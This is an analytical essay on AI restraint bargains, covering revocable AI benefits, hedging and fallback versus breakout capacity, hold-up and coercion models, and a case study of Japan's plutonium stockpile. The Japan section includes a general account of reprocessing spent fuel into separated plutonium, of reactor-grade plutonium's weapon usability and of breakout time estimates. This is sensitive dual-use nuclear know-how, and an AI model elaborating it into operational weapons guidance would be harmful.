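# Hedging against revocable AI benefits: why states that accept restraint may keep the means to build

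## The bargain: AI benefits in return for restraint

A restraint bargain is an agreement in which a state forgoes developing frontier AI in return for benefits. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of training them. The benefits could be money, access to finished models over the internet, specialized chips, or compute (the computing power used to train and run models, mostly from such chips in data centers). The provider is the state that supplies the benefits, and the recipient is the state that receives them and accepts the restraint. If the recipient breaks its word, the provider can stop the supply.

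No such bargain is in force for AI. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit who can buy advanced AI chips, but no state has promised to refrain from developing frontier AI in exchange for anything. There are only proposals, and some of their proponents acknowledge that a treaty is a long way off. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a detailed plan for a halt but add that the political will for it does not yet exist.

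Many of the proposals borrow from nuclear diplomacy. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT, in force since 1970), states without nuclear weapons promise not to build or acquire them, and the treaty couples that promise with a right to peaceful nuclear technology such as power reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian material is not diverted to weapons. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) summarizes it, Article III restricts parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the agency's safeguards. Making a benefit depend on the recipient's conduct in this way is usually called conditionality. A member may withdraw from the treaty if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision, but withdrawals can be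 disputed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

Scholars disagree about how well lessons from nuclear policy apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons, along with the standard objections: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, it is harder to detect, and private companies do much of the work. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on the two being alike, because it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right. Although it is still only an analogy, it is somewhat stronger than usual here, because the question is how states behave when someone else controls their supply.

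### What the proposals would exchange

The best-known scheme, *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), takes its name from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. It proposes that the United States and its allies found a club whose members regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and together keep non-members from undercutting them. The shared benefits are an incentive to accept the other two commitments. The benefits on offer include subsidized access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, training for domestic staff, and cash, and O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to choose among them. A member that breaks the rules risks being expelled and therefore losing frontier hardware and software.

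Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies on chips alone. A new international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI, and participating states would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to countries the agency found compliant. A country that fell out of compliance could earn back its access. Belfield thinks the leverage would be stronger than in the nuclear case, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

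O'Keefe and Belfield want states to regulate frontier AI, but a member that complied could keep training it, so neither scheme is a restraint bargain in the strict sense. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort what a leading state could share into development resources, access to models, and financial proceeds, and they list persuading other states not to race as one motive for sharing. They argue that if the promise to share is credible, a lagging state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the benefits than by entering a risky contest it would probably lose. Scher and colleagues go further and would stop everyone, including the leaders, by capping the computation used in a training run and tracking chips to verify the cap.

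From here on, "the full bargain" means abstention, taken from one group of proposals, combined with conditional supply, taken from the other. Whether the provider also restrains itself matters, for a reason explained below in the discussion of chips.

### Which benefits a provider can take back

A revocable benefit is one that the provider can stop after it has begun, and a cutoff is the withdrawal of a benefit, for a breach or any other reason. Some benefits are easier to withdraw than others, and the table lists them from easiest to hardest. A model's "weights" are its trained parameters, the file needed to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

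| Benefit | What the provider can do | What the recipient still has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | Disable the accounts, within hours | Experience, and software built around a model that no longer answers |
| Compute hosted abroad | Close the accounts or reassign the machines | Skills, plus any data and models copied out in time |
| Chips already delivered | Refuse new chips and support; disable the old ones only if they contain a remote switch | Working machines that age |
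| Downloaded weights | Withhold later versions | The model, for as long as there is hardware to run it |
| Trained people | Try to hire them away | The skills of everyone who stays |

Dennis and colleagues describe both ends of this scale. A provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access to cloud compute as it likes, while capabilities that have spread widely are, under some modes of access, practically impossible to recall. Their report also complicates the last row, because reportedly only one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. A provider can't take back an education, but a country can still lose the people it trained to high salaries elsewhere.

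Delivered chips are partly revocable, and how revocable depends on engineering that does not yet exist at scale. Belfield describes a co-processor on the chip that needs a regularly renewed, cryptographically signed certificate from the other party. Without the certificate, the chip slows down or stops. A shipment of such chips would be nearly as revocable as an internet account. Even without the co-processor, Belfield argues, chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation falls behind within years or even months and a buyer who loses access to the next one can no longer compete.

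That last argument assumes that the frontier keeps moving, as it would under a bargain in which the provider goes on developing AI and only the recipient abstains. If everybody stopped at a fixed limit, as Scher and colleagues propose, old chips would lose much less of their value, because the models a state would want to match would stop improving. A stockpile would then be a better hedge than Belfield's reasoning suggests.

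The benefits in the table that are hardest to withdraw are also the ones that build capability in the recipient. A cutoff doesn't remove engineers or a working data center, because that capability is already in the country. O'Keefe worries that a recipient might defect from the agreement and keep the compute and weights, so he wants benefits that empower recipients but are also robust to their defection. He leaves open how to get both. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines technology transfer and capacity-building with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, and it faces the same tension. A provider who wants leverage will prefer to offer the benefits at the top of the table, which are easier to withdraw, while a recipient who worries about a cutoff will ask for those at the bottom.

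(Money doesn't fit the scale very well. A provider can halt future payments but not recover what the recipient has spent, and the recipient may have spent it on chips.)

### Hedging, latency, and two kinds of capacity

Nuclear scholars use the terms latency and hedging to describe states that could build a weapon but haven't. A state has latency if it has the means to build a forgone technology fairly quickly, whether or not it intends to. Hedging is the policy of keeping or building capability to make a later change of course easier. The nuclear-policy scholar Ariel Levite identified nuclear hedging as a national strategy between pursuing the bomb and rolling a program back, and used it to help explain why the widespread proliferation feared in the 1960s never happened. On that account, hedging is partly good news, because many states kept the option to build a weapon and went no further.

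Researchers once coded countries as either nuclear or non-nuclear. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin, 2019) describes how newer work replaced those two categories with a spectrum that includes positions short of a full deterrent, such as latency and hedging.

Other states can see a country's AI latency but mostly can't see its intentions. A country with a big commercial cloud industry and good universities has some latency even if it never decided to seek it. Levite (2019) urges scholars to consider alternative explanations for the nuclear activity they observe. Japan's plutonium stockpile is the standard example, since some see it as a weapons option and others as a by-product of energy policy. The same caution applies when a government builds a national data center in the name of sovereignty.

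For AI, there is a further distinction between fallback capacity and breakout capacity, and nearly all of the later argument depends on it. Fallback capacity lets a state go on using adequate AI after a provider cuts off access. If a recipient's hospitals, tax office and cyber-defense teams all run on the provider's model, an open-weight model on domestic servers, with people who can operate it, might be enough. Breakout capacity would let the recipient resume the frontier development it has forgone. This requires training clusters, research staff who know how to use them, and a great deal of money. Breakout time is the interval between the decision to abandon restraint and possession of the forgone capability.

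Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, draw much the same line, although they write about dependence in general rather than a treaty. They think small and middle powers can control inference (the running of an existing model), deployment and data, but that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. If they are right, most recipients could afford a fallback, but few could afford much breakout capacity.

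Treaty drafters could put the legal boundary in roughly the same place. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that prohibits training runs above a compute threshold but permits inference on existing AI systems, on the ground that these are not catastrophically dangerous. A fallback would be lawful under rules like that. The boundary is much less clear in practice, because many of the same chips and engineers can serve either a fallback or a forbidden training run.

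Breakout time can also shrink after the parties sign an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between rival powers in which a country may advance in secret. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so as the months pass, a secret program needs less time to reach the frozen frontier and the others have less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts only through month 18.9 unless the parties add something such as verified joint progress on safety or cheaper monitoring. That figure depends on the numbers chosen for the example and is not a sound basis for planning. The mechanism is more general, and a recipient that only kept its data centers up to date would also increase its latency, without ever deciding to hedge.

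### Why the supply might stop

The proposals mostly have one kind of cutoff in mind. The recipient trains a forbidden model, someone detects it, and the benefits end. A recipient that means to keep its word has no need to insure against this. (One that means to cheat certainly does, which is why providers look at any insurance with suspicion.)

But a provider can also accuse a recipient wrongly, by mistake or as a pretext. O'Keefe expects the club to find violations through inspections, mutual evaluation, and the intelligence and law-enforcement work of its most influential members, so the accuser may well be the state that controls the supply. He also concedes that nobody yet knows whether verification can work at an acceptable cost, and poor verification produces false alarms as well as missed violations. Dennis and colleagues describe a recipient that comes to rely on foreign models for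 growth and public services, and a provider that then threatens to revoke access unless the recipient adopts certain policies. Their example is plain coercion, but under a restraint bargain such a provider could claim a legal ground for the threat by alleging a breach.

Finally, the supply can stop for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a change of government, a war, or a security scare in the provider's capital. In the one large case so far, in June 2026, a US licensing order led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all users, including those in allied countries, although nobody had accused these users of breaking a promise.

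A recipient can prevent only a cutoff that responds to a real breach. Perfect compliance doesn't protect it from a false accusation or a domestic crisis in the provider's country, so even a sincere recipient has some reason to keep something in reserve. Dennis and colleagues add that a state that has planned around shared benefits and then loses them can end up more vulnerable than it was before. These risks weaken providers' reasonable hope that a country with good AI service from abroad will see less point in building its own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expressed this hope when it advised the US government to support access to valuable AI applications in order to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Access may have that effect as long as the country trusts the service to continue. But a restraint bargain relies on recipients knowing that the benefits can be withdrawn,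 and that threat may lead them to keep the capability the bargain requires them to give up.

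## When insurance against a cutoff is worth its cost

A recipient that worries about a cutoff can pay every year to keep a fallback ready, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance. Let L be the loss it would suffer in a year without access, r the share of that loss the fallback would recover, p the chance of a cutoff in any given year, and C the yearly cost of the fallback. A risk-neutral state, meaning one that cares only about its average losses, pays when

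p × r × L > C

Suppose L = 100, r = 0.4 and C = 6, which are invented numbers in arbitrary units. The fallback would save 40 in a year without access, so it breaks even when the yearly chance of a cutoff is 6/40, or 15 percent. A state that puts the chance at 5 percent expects to save only 2 by spending 6, so it does without the fallback. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects to save 8, so the fallback is worth paying for.

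The value of r varies a lot with the use. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much cyber-defense work, such as sorting logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model, so a fallback would recover most of that loss. It would help less against attackers who have newer models, since a cutoff wouldn't take those models away from them. A half-built fallback may also be worth much less than half as much as a complete one. In the planning model of national AI spending in *Sovereign AI* (2025), control over models depends on both data and computing infrastructure, so spending on models achieves little if either lags.

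The inequality as it stands assumes that a cutoff lasts exactly one year, that the state is indifferent to risk, and that the fallback works from the day the state starts paying. Dropping these assumptions one at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Break-even yearly chance of a cutoff |
|---|---|
| No change | 15% |
| The government counts losses in a crisis double | 7.5% |
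| A cutoff lasts three years | 5% |
| A cutoff lasts 19 days | Above 100% |
| Two years of construction, then five of service, at 6 a year throughout | 21% |

Counting crisis losses double is a crude way to represent risk aversion, but a government has good reason to do something like it if the losses would affect hospitals or the power grid.

In June 2026, the more widely used of the two models returned nineteen days after the US licensing order. If cutoffs were that short, the state in the example would need almost three a year before its fallback paid for itself. This understates the fallback's value, because the damage is probably worst in the first days, before anyone has rerouted the work. Still, a government would have little reason to buy insurance if it considered the June 2026 cutoff typical, though it might have plenty if it took that cutoff as proof that a much longer one was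 possible.

Slow construction raises the break-even chance, because the state pays for years before it has any cover. But it also means the state can't wait for the danger to become obvious. A state that could assemble a fallback in a week wouldn't need to keep one, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that power and cooling for large data centers take years to arrange. If a state waits until the yearly chance of a cutoff has reached 20 percent and then needs three years to build, it has a 49 percent chance of losing access before it finishes. So the state has to base p on a forecast of the provider's politics several years ahead, when a government that nobody has elected yet may well be in power.

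Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running models, enough for government and critical services, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose the yearly cost is $100 million, with p at 5 percent and r at 0.4. The fallback is then worth its cost if a year without access would cost the state at least $5 billion, or 1 percent of output in a $500 billion economy. (A system of that size wouldn't serve every office in the country, so 0.4 is probably generous.) A one-gigawatt data center like those leading developers are building is priced at close to $40 billion, or $8 billion a year if written off over five years. Even if it recovered the whole loss from a cutoff, that loss would have to reach $160 billion a year, almost a third of the state's output, to justify the expense. Fear of a cutoff can explain why an ordinary recipient would want a fallback,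 but it can hardly explain breakout capacity on that scale.

### What sets the chance of a cutoff

For a recipient that intends to comply, p covers only undeserved cutoffs, those caused by error, pretext or unrelated policy. All of these depend on how freely the provider's officials can stop the supply and whose evidence they can act on.

If a provider could stop the supply only for a breach of its conditions, and never misjudged or lied about one, a recipient that complied would face no risk of a cutoff, however strict the conditions were. A fallback would then be a waste of money. But users might have a great deal to insure against if a provider set no conditions and could switch the service off whenever it liked.

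Satellite navigation comes close to that last case. The United States made no bargain with the users of its GPS signal, but it deliberately degraded the civilian version until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by building their own systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that such assurances are never fully credible, even between allies. That is a little strong, since Europe also wanted a space industry, but three duplicate systems are hard to explain without some distrust of the United States.

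National AI programs also suggest that governments want insurance against losing access. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted nearly 130 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from roughly 40 in about 30 countries in 2024. None of those governments had promised to refrain from frontier development in return for AI, and the count predates the June cutoff. Chavez thinks many of them want protection from Washington, which could rewrite its rules, cut back access or exploit their dependence. He also lists other motives, including data protection, economic development and national languages, so only part of the growth is insurance.

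A state can also lose the benefits of a conditional bargain while keeping its side of it. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement under which Iran had limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and reimposed the sanctions, even though IAEA inspectors had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

So far this suggests that a complying state insures against a cutoff because it distrusts the provider's discretion, not because the benefits are conditional. But the argument assumes the state is sure it will always want to comply, and few states can be. A new government may inherit a promise it did not make, a rival might make a sudden advance, or the provider might drop its own restraint. A state that might one day want to leave has to consider a cutoff that the terms would fully justify. In that case conditionality itself is the reason to insure, and a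 more trustworthy provider does not weaken that reason, because reliable enforcement makes the cutoff more certain.

The two risks add together. In the worked example, a state that sees a 5 percent yearly chance of an undeserved cutoff wouldn't pay for a fallback. Neither would a state that trusted the provider completely but saw a 12 percent chance that it would itself want to leave. A state that sees both risks faces a combined chance of about 17 percent and would pay for the fallback.

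A fallback is enough for a state that fears being cut off by mistake or on a whim, but one that wants to be free to change its mind about an agreement not to build frontier AI also needs breakout capacity. Leaving the agreement would achieve little if the state couldn't then build any. What a recipient buys is therefore some evidence of what it is worried about, though only weak evidence if the same chips and engineers would serve both purposes.

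### Dependence as leverage

A provider can also profit from threatening a cutoff without carrying it out. Suppose that when a recipient signs, it would lose only 10 a year without the provider's AI, because few people use the AI yet. Over the next five years, the recipient rebuilds its tax office and hospitals around the service, and the loss grows to 100. The provider can now demand a concession worth almost 100 a year for continued access, and the recipient is still better off agreeing. If the recipient has a fallback that recovers 40 of that loss, the provider can extract at most 60.

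Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that pays off only while a relationship lasts, and once it has sunk the money, the other party uses that dependence to renegotiate. *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* (McLaren 1997) shows that this can happen to a small country that expects to negotiate free trade with a large one. Its investors commit to export industries that depend on the large country, which ruins the small country's bargaining power before the talks begin. The small country can end up worse off than if it had never traded. McLaren adds that the ordinary gains from trade outweigh this effect under some conditions, such as when the two countries are dissimilar enough.

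Each investor in McLaren's model makes a sensible private decision, but none considers the harm to the country's bargaining position. AI adoption would probably work the same way, with each hospital or bank choosing the best service available.

A state can guard against a cutoff by not relying on the benefit. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, describes political hold-up, in which a state forgoes a productive investment because it would let another state extract political concessions. A recipient that did this would sign the bargain but barely use the benefit. That is bad for both sides, because the recipient gains little and the provider has little to withdraw. Relying on the benefit only in part may work better. *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment*, a reply to McLaren, finds that a small country can do better than it would without trade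 if it specializes only partly in exports. The AI equivalent would be to adopt the provider's models widely while keeping a few essential services able to run without them.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) describes the same choice as one between dependency and weakness. States that adopt American or Chinese systems expose themselves to data theft, restricted service and worse terms of trade, while states that hold back risk falling behind economically and militarily. The paper rejects both options, along with reliance on open-weight models, and urges middle-sized economies to pool their resources and build frontier models together. A restraint bargain would forbid this, so if the paper is right that the lesser hedges are inadequate, a recipient would give up its best protection against the provider.

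### Why the leverage collects in few hands

McLaren's model has one large country and one small one. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look instead at global networks. Businesses seeking efficiency converge on a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. Once almost everyone uses a hub, leaving it is expensive for any single user. A state with legal authority over the hub can then cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or read the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

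To use a hub against other states, a state needs laws and agencies that let it do so, as well as authority over the hub. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had both, so they could monitor other states and cut them off. On the internet, according to Farrell and Newman, the United States could only monitor them, because it had no institutions for making its e-commerce companies cut them off. For AI, it now has such institutions. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States first enforced export controls against access to a running model in June 2026.

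The panopticon effect gives a recipient another reason to keep some AI at home, even if the recipient is certain the service will never stop. A foreign company that hosts a ministry's AI may be able to see what the ministry asks. Under a restraint bargain, the provider might want this visibility so it can check for forbidden work.

Farrell and Newman expect the targets of such pressure, and states that fear becoming targets, to insulate themselves. They cite China, which began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips when the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from global supply chains. They also say their theory doesn't apply to the oil market, which has so many sellers that no state controls a single point through which supplies must pass. If good open-weight models keep coming from several countries, part of the AI market may come to resemble the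 oil market more than SWIFT.

### A model of coercion and insulation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this formally in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. They use financial services as their example but mean it to cover any sector with strong economies of scale. The model has one dominant state, the "hegemon", and several identical smaller countries. Firms in each smaller country can use the hegemon's service, a domestic alternative, or a mixture. The hegemon's service improves as more firms worldwide use it, whereas the domestic one improves only as more firms at home use it.

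The order of moves matters. All the governments begin by setting taxes and subsidies on their own firms, and they can't revise these later. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: make a payment and change how much of each service you use, or lose access. After that, production takes place. A firm accepts as long as

V − T ≥ V°

where V is what it earns with access, T is the payment and V° is what it would earn without access. The hegemon raises T until the two sides are equal, so the firm keeps exactly V°, however valuable the hegemon's service is.

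A government that foresees this has no reason to care about V, so it tries to raise V°. When firms use the foreign service, they use the domestic alternative less, which makes it worse. In the simplest version of the model, each government therefore subsidizes the home service and bans the foreign one completely. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and in their general version governments only tend toward such policies. The hegemon presses firms in these countries to use their domestic alternative less, because that makes its threat stronger.

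Every firm in the model accepts the offer, so none loses access. States still pay for insulation even though the chance of an actual cutoff is zero. The inequality at the start of this section leaves out this motive, so it understates how much insurance a worried recipient might buy.

This insulation is wasteful when states don't coordinate. A country that leaves the hegemon's network makes the service a little worse for everyone who stays, and its government ignores that harm. Other countries then have more reason to leave, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop". In the simple version of their model, all the countries would be better off with no coercion and no defenses against it.

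The hegemon also loses when a smaller country insulates itself, so it can gain by committing to take less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 and V° is 40, so the hegemon takes 60. If the smaller country can raise V° to 50 by spending 6, it will, since it then keeps 44 instead of 40, and the hegemon's share drops to 50. If the hegemon instead makes a binding promise never to take more than 52, the country keeps 48 without spending anything. Both sides are better off because they divide the 6 that would have gone on insulation. Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this in which the hegemon commits itself to a small enough share of V, and they interpret international institutions such as the World Trade Organization partly as commitments of this kind. The result depends on the promise being credible, and their model doesn't explain how a powerful state makes it credible.

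In a restraint bargain, the recipient promises not to develop frontier AI, which lowers its V° by treaty, an effect their model leaves out. The provider may ask for this promise purely for safety. But a hegemon that wanted only power would make a very similar demand, and a suspicious recipient may not be able to tell the difference.

The model also implies that a modest alternative can remove much of the hegemon's leverage, because power grows disproportionately as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. The difference between 95 percent and 85 percent is large. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global AI compute at about 75 percent and China's at 15. For a recipient that agreed to avoid Chinese suppliers, the American share of the remaining compute would be about 88 percent. (Shares of compute are only a stand-in, since the model measures what a country's firms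 spend.) Even a small independent supply could therefore be worth more to such a state than its output alone suggests.

### When the provider needs the recipient

The main counterargument is that dependence is usually mutual. Farrell and Newman attribute this view to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that global networks make states vulnerable to each other and so make coercion less effective. If a cutoff would also hurt the provider, it should be slower to order one, which lowers p and weakens the threat.

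*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) has a bargaining model in which this is easy to see. One country starts a trade crisis to extract a concession from another, and the concession they settle on is

x = ½ × (target's loss − coercer's loss)

where each loss is the political pressure that a government faces during the crisis. If the recipient's loss is 100 and the provider's is 20, the provider gets 40. A fallback that cuts the recipient's loss to 60 reduces the concession to 20. If the losses are equal, the provider gets nothing. So a recipient could protect itself by making itself harder to do without, instead of building a fallback. The model also allows for a public norm against giving in to coercion, which lets a government endure some shortages before it feels any pressure.

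Some states have a counterweight to a cutoff because they supply something the provider needs. Woodward and Rogoyski mention Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. Chavez thinks partners that help produce the AI supply chain, instead of only buying from it, gain leverage because everyone then needs the network to keep running. He concedes that not every partner can play that role. A small recipient that buys AI services and sells nothing the provider needs is in a much weaker position, since the provider would lose little revenue by cutting it off.

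Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes withdrawing service commercially unattractive. The government's order overrode that interest in June 2026. Officials make the decision, and in a security scare they may give little weight to the companies' lost revenue. Commercial pressure may do more to shorten a cutoff than to prevent one. Exemptions for trusted partners followed the order within two weeks, and general access to one of the models followed within three. A shorter cutoff would still help recipients a good deal, because in the worked example the length of a cutoff matters as much as its probability.

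However, mutual dependence also makes a restraint bargain harder to enforce. If cutting off a loyal recipient would hurt the provider too much, the provider will also struggle to cut off one that cheats.

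## Japan's plutonium: weapons option, fuel insurance or by-product

Japan is probably the closest real case to the recipient described in the last section. It promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons. It buys its uranium abroad, needs American permission to process its used reactor fuel, and relies on American nuclear forces to deter an attack. Any of these arrangements could end. Japan also owns more than 44 metric tons of plutonium, enough for several thousand bombs. People have argued for decades about whether it keeps the plutonium as insurance and, if so, against what.

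### How reactor fuel becomes bomb material

Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is nearly all uranium. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which makes up about 1 percent of the fuel by the time operators remove it. That plutonium is hard to steal or use in a bomb because the spent fuel also contains waste so radioactive that people can handle it only from behind thick shielding.

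Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Workers chop up the fuel by remote control, dissolve it in nitric acid, and add a solvent that picks up the uranium and plutonium and leaves the waste behind. A further chemical step separates the two metals. Japanese plants then mix the plutonium with some uranium to make powder for mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which some ordinary reactors can burn. Recovering plutonium for a bomb is far easier from that powder than from spent fuel, because the most intense radiation is gone.

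Japan's plutonium isn't ideal for weapons. Fuel that spends years in a reactor builds up plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that can start a bomb's chain reaction too early. Weapon makers prefer material that is more than 90 percent plutonium-239, whereas fissile isotopes make up about 67 percent of the stock held in Japan. But *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, a 2013 study by Samuels and Schoff, notes that the US Department of Energy reports that reactor-grade plutonium could make reliable weapons. Samuels and Schoff think that using it would take Japan extra time and trouble, and that highly enriched uranium from its centrifuge plant would be the likelier route.

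A usable weapon requires much more than plutonium. According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan lacks reliable delivery vehicles, a full command system, a safe place to test, ways to hide weapons from a first strike, and expertise in warhead design. It also seems to have little experience working with plutonium metal. But its researchers excel in related fields such as shock physics and explosive shaping, and its space program has built large solid-fuel rockets.

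Estimates of Japan's breakout time range from less than six months to at least a decade, partly because some authors mean a single bomb and others mean an arsenal that could survive an attack. A secret study for the Japanese government in 2006 estimated that it would take at least three to five years to reach trial production of a miniaturized warhead. *Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard, 2022) reports that analysts often put the figure at six months to a year, but defines breakout time as the time needed to produce the material for a first device. Japan already has the material, so most of those months would presumably go into building the device.

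### Where the plutonium is

Japan had 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Japan stored 9.9 tons at home, 21.7 in the United Kingdom and 12.8 in France. British and French plants separated the overseas plutonium from Japanese spent fuel under contract, and Japan plans to bring it home as MOX fuel. About 7 of the 9.9 tons in Japan are powder or other material in process, and the rest is in finished fuel assemblies.

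The amount of plutonium held in Japan rose by 15 percent during 2025, although Japan separated none that year. The whole increase came from a shipment of finished fuel from France for two reactors at Takahama. Plutonium in finished fuel is less convenient for weapons and closer to use in a reactor, but a neighbor that tracked only the amount on Japanese soil would have seen a worrying jump.

Japan's plutonium stockpile has barely changed for years. It was 44.3 tons at the end of 2011, rose to about 47, and has since fallen back.

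### How Japan came to have it

Japan has little fuel of its own, and its first long-term nuclear plan, in 1956, aimed at a closed fuel cycle. This means reprocessing spent fuel and using the recovered plutonium as new fuel. The planners hoped eventually to run fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, so that uranium imported once could supply power for a very long time. Hughes (2007) points out in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* that other governments accepted this strategy as legitimate in the 1960s, though they later abandoned it.

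Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, was ready just as the United States turned against reprocessing. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, and in April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and pressed other countries to hold back too. Japan needed American consent to run Tokai because the fuel came from the United States. After months of argument, the two governments agreed in September 1977 to let the plant process up to 99 tons of American-origin fuel over two years.

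Japan had done nothing to provoke its supplier's change of policy, which was a response to events elsewhere. Japan responded by keeping the plant and seeking permission that would be harder to withdraw. It got this in the cooperation agreement that took effect in 1988, in which the United States approved reprocessing in advance for 30 years. Acton (2015), in *A Realistic Approach to Solving Japan's Plutonium Problem*, notes that the only other non-nuclear-weapon states with such blanket approval were members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

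The 30 years ran out in July 2018. Neither government asked to renegotiate, so the agreement stayed in force automatically, but either side can now end it on six months' notice. On paper, the permission is therefore much more revocable than it was before. If Japan's reprocessing is a hedge against dependence on the United States, it is a strange one, because the United States could withdraw its consent. (The plutonium that Japan has already separated would still exist.)

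Also in July 2018, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government body, adopted a guideline to reduce the stock. Japan had long promised not to hold plutonium without a purpose, but Acton had pointed out that the promise set no limit on the time between separation and use, so plutonium that a utility meant to burn in 30 years would not count as excess. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the stock fell by 1.6 tons in 2018, to 45.7 tons, because reactors had burned more MOX fuel. The decline has since stalled, and in 2025 no reactor burned any newly loaded plutonium.

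Tokai's much larger successor is at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori. Japan Nuclear Fuel, a company owned mainly by the electric utilities, began building it in 1993 and meant to finish in 1997. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), blames the delays partly on the company's lack of expertise. Tests from 2006 to 2008 revealed problems with turning waste into glass, and new safety standards followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. The company postponed completion for the 27th time in August 2024, after the regulator questioned its earthquake modeling. The deadline is now March 2027. The governor of Aomori has said completion "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), while the national government says the date hasn't changed.

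If Rokkasho opens, the stock could start growing again. The company plans to separate 0.6 tons of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 3.2 tons a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). But the neighboring factory that would turn the plutonium into fuel won't start producing fuel until fiscal 2030. Acton had urged Japan to promise not to run Rokkasho before the fuel factory was ready.

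### The case for a deliberate weapons option

Some Japanese officials have explicitly valued the nuclear program as a route to weapons. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had his government declare that the constitution allowed nuclear weapons for self-defense. In 1969 a secret planning committee in the Foreign Ministry recommended that Japan hold no nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the "economic and technical potential" to make them, whether or not it joined the NPT. After Fukushima, when the industry was in danger of closing, Defense Minister Satoshi Morimoto argued for saving it as the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister, wanted to keep the reactors because they would let Japan "produce a nuclear warhead in a short amount of time".

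Levite called Japan the most salient example of nuclear hedging, and Samuels and Schoff agree. In their account, Japan hedges by repeatedly asking the United States to reconfirm that it would defend Japan with nuclear weapons, and by maintaining the foundations of a weapons program in case that promise fails.

These statements are good evidence that some officials wanted a weapons option, but weaker evidence that anyone built the plants to provide it. The Foreign Ministry committee met 13 years after the first fuel-cycle plan, and Ishiba and Morimoto were defending an industry that badly needed new arguments. Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, says it is still impossible to prove a coordinated strategy of latency at the highest levels. None of the best-known government studies, from 1968, 1970 and 1995, favored a national weapons program. Albessard adds that China, North Korea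 and Russia would notice any attempt to build a bomb, so Japan would be most exposed while building it.

Hughes concludes that Japan has not hedged as a coherent national strategy. He doesn't rule out hedging entirely, because successive cabinets took care to keep nuclear weapons constitutional. The 2019 article *Dynamic institutionalization* says more bluntly, "There is no 'nuclear hedge.'"

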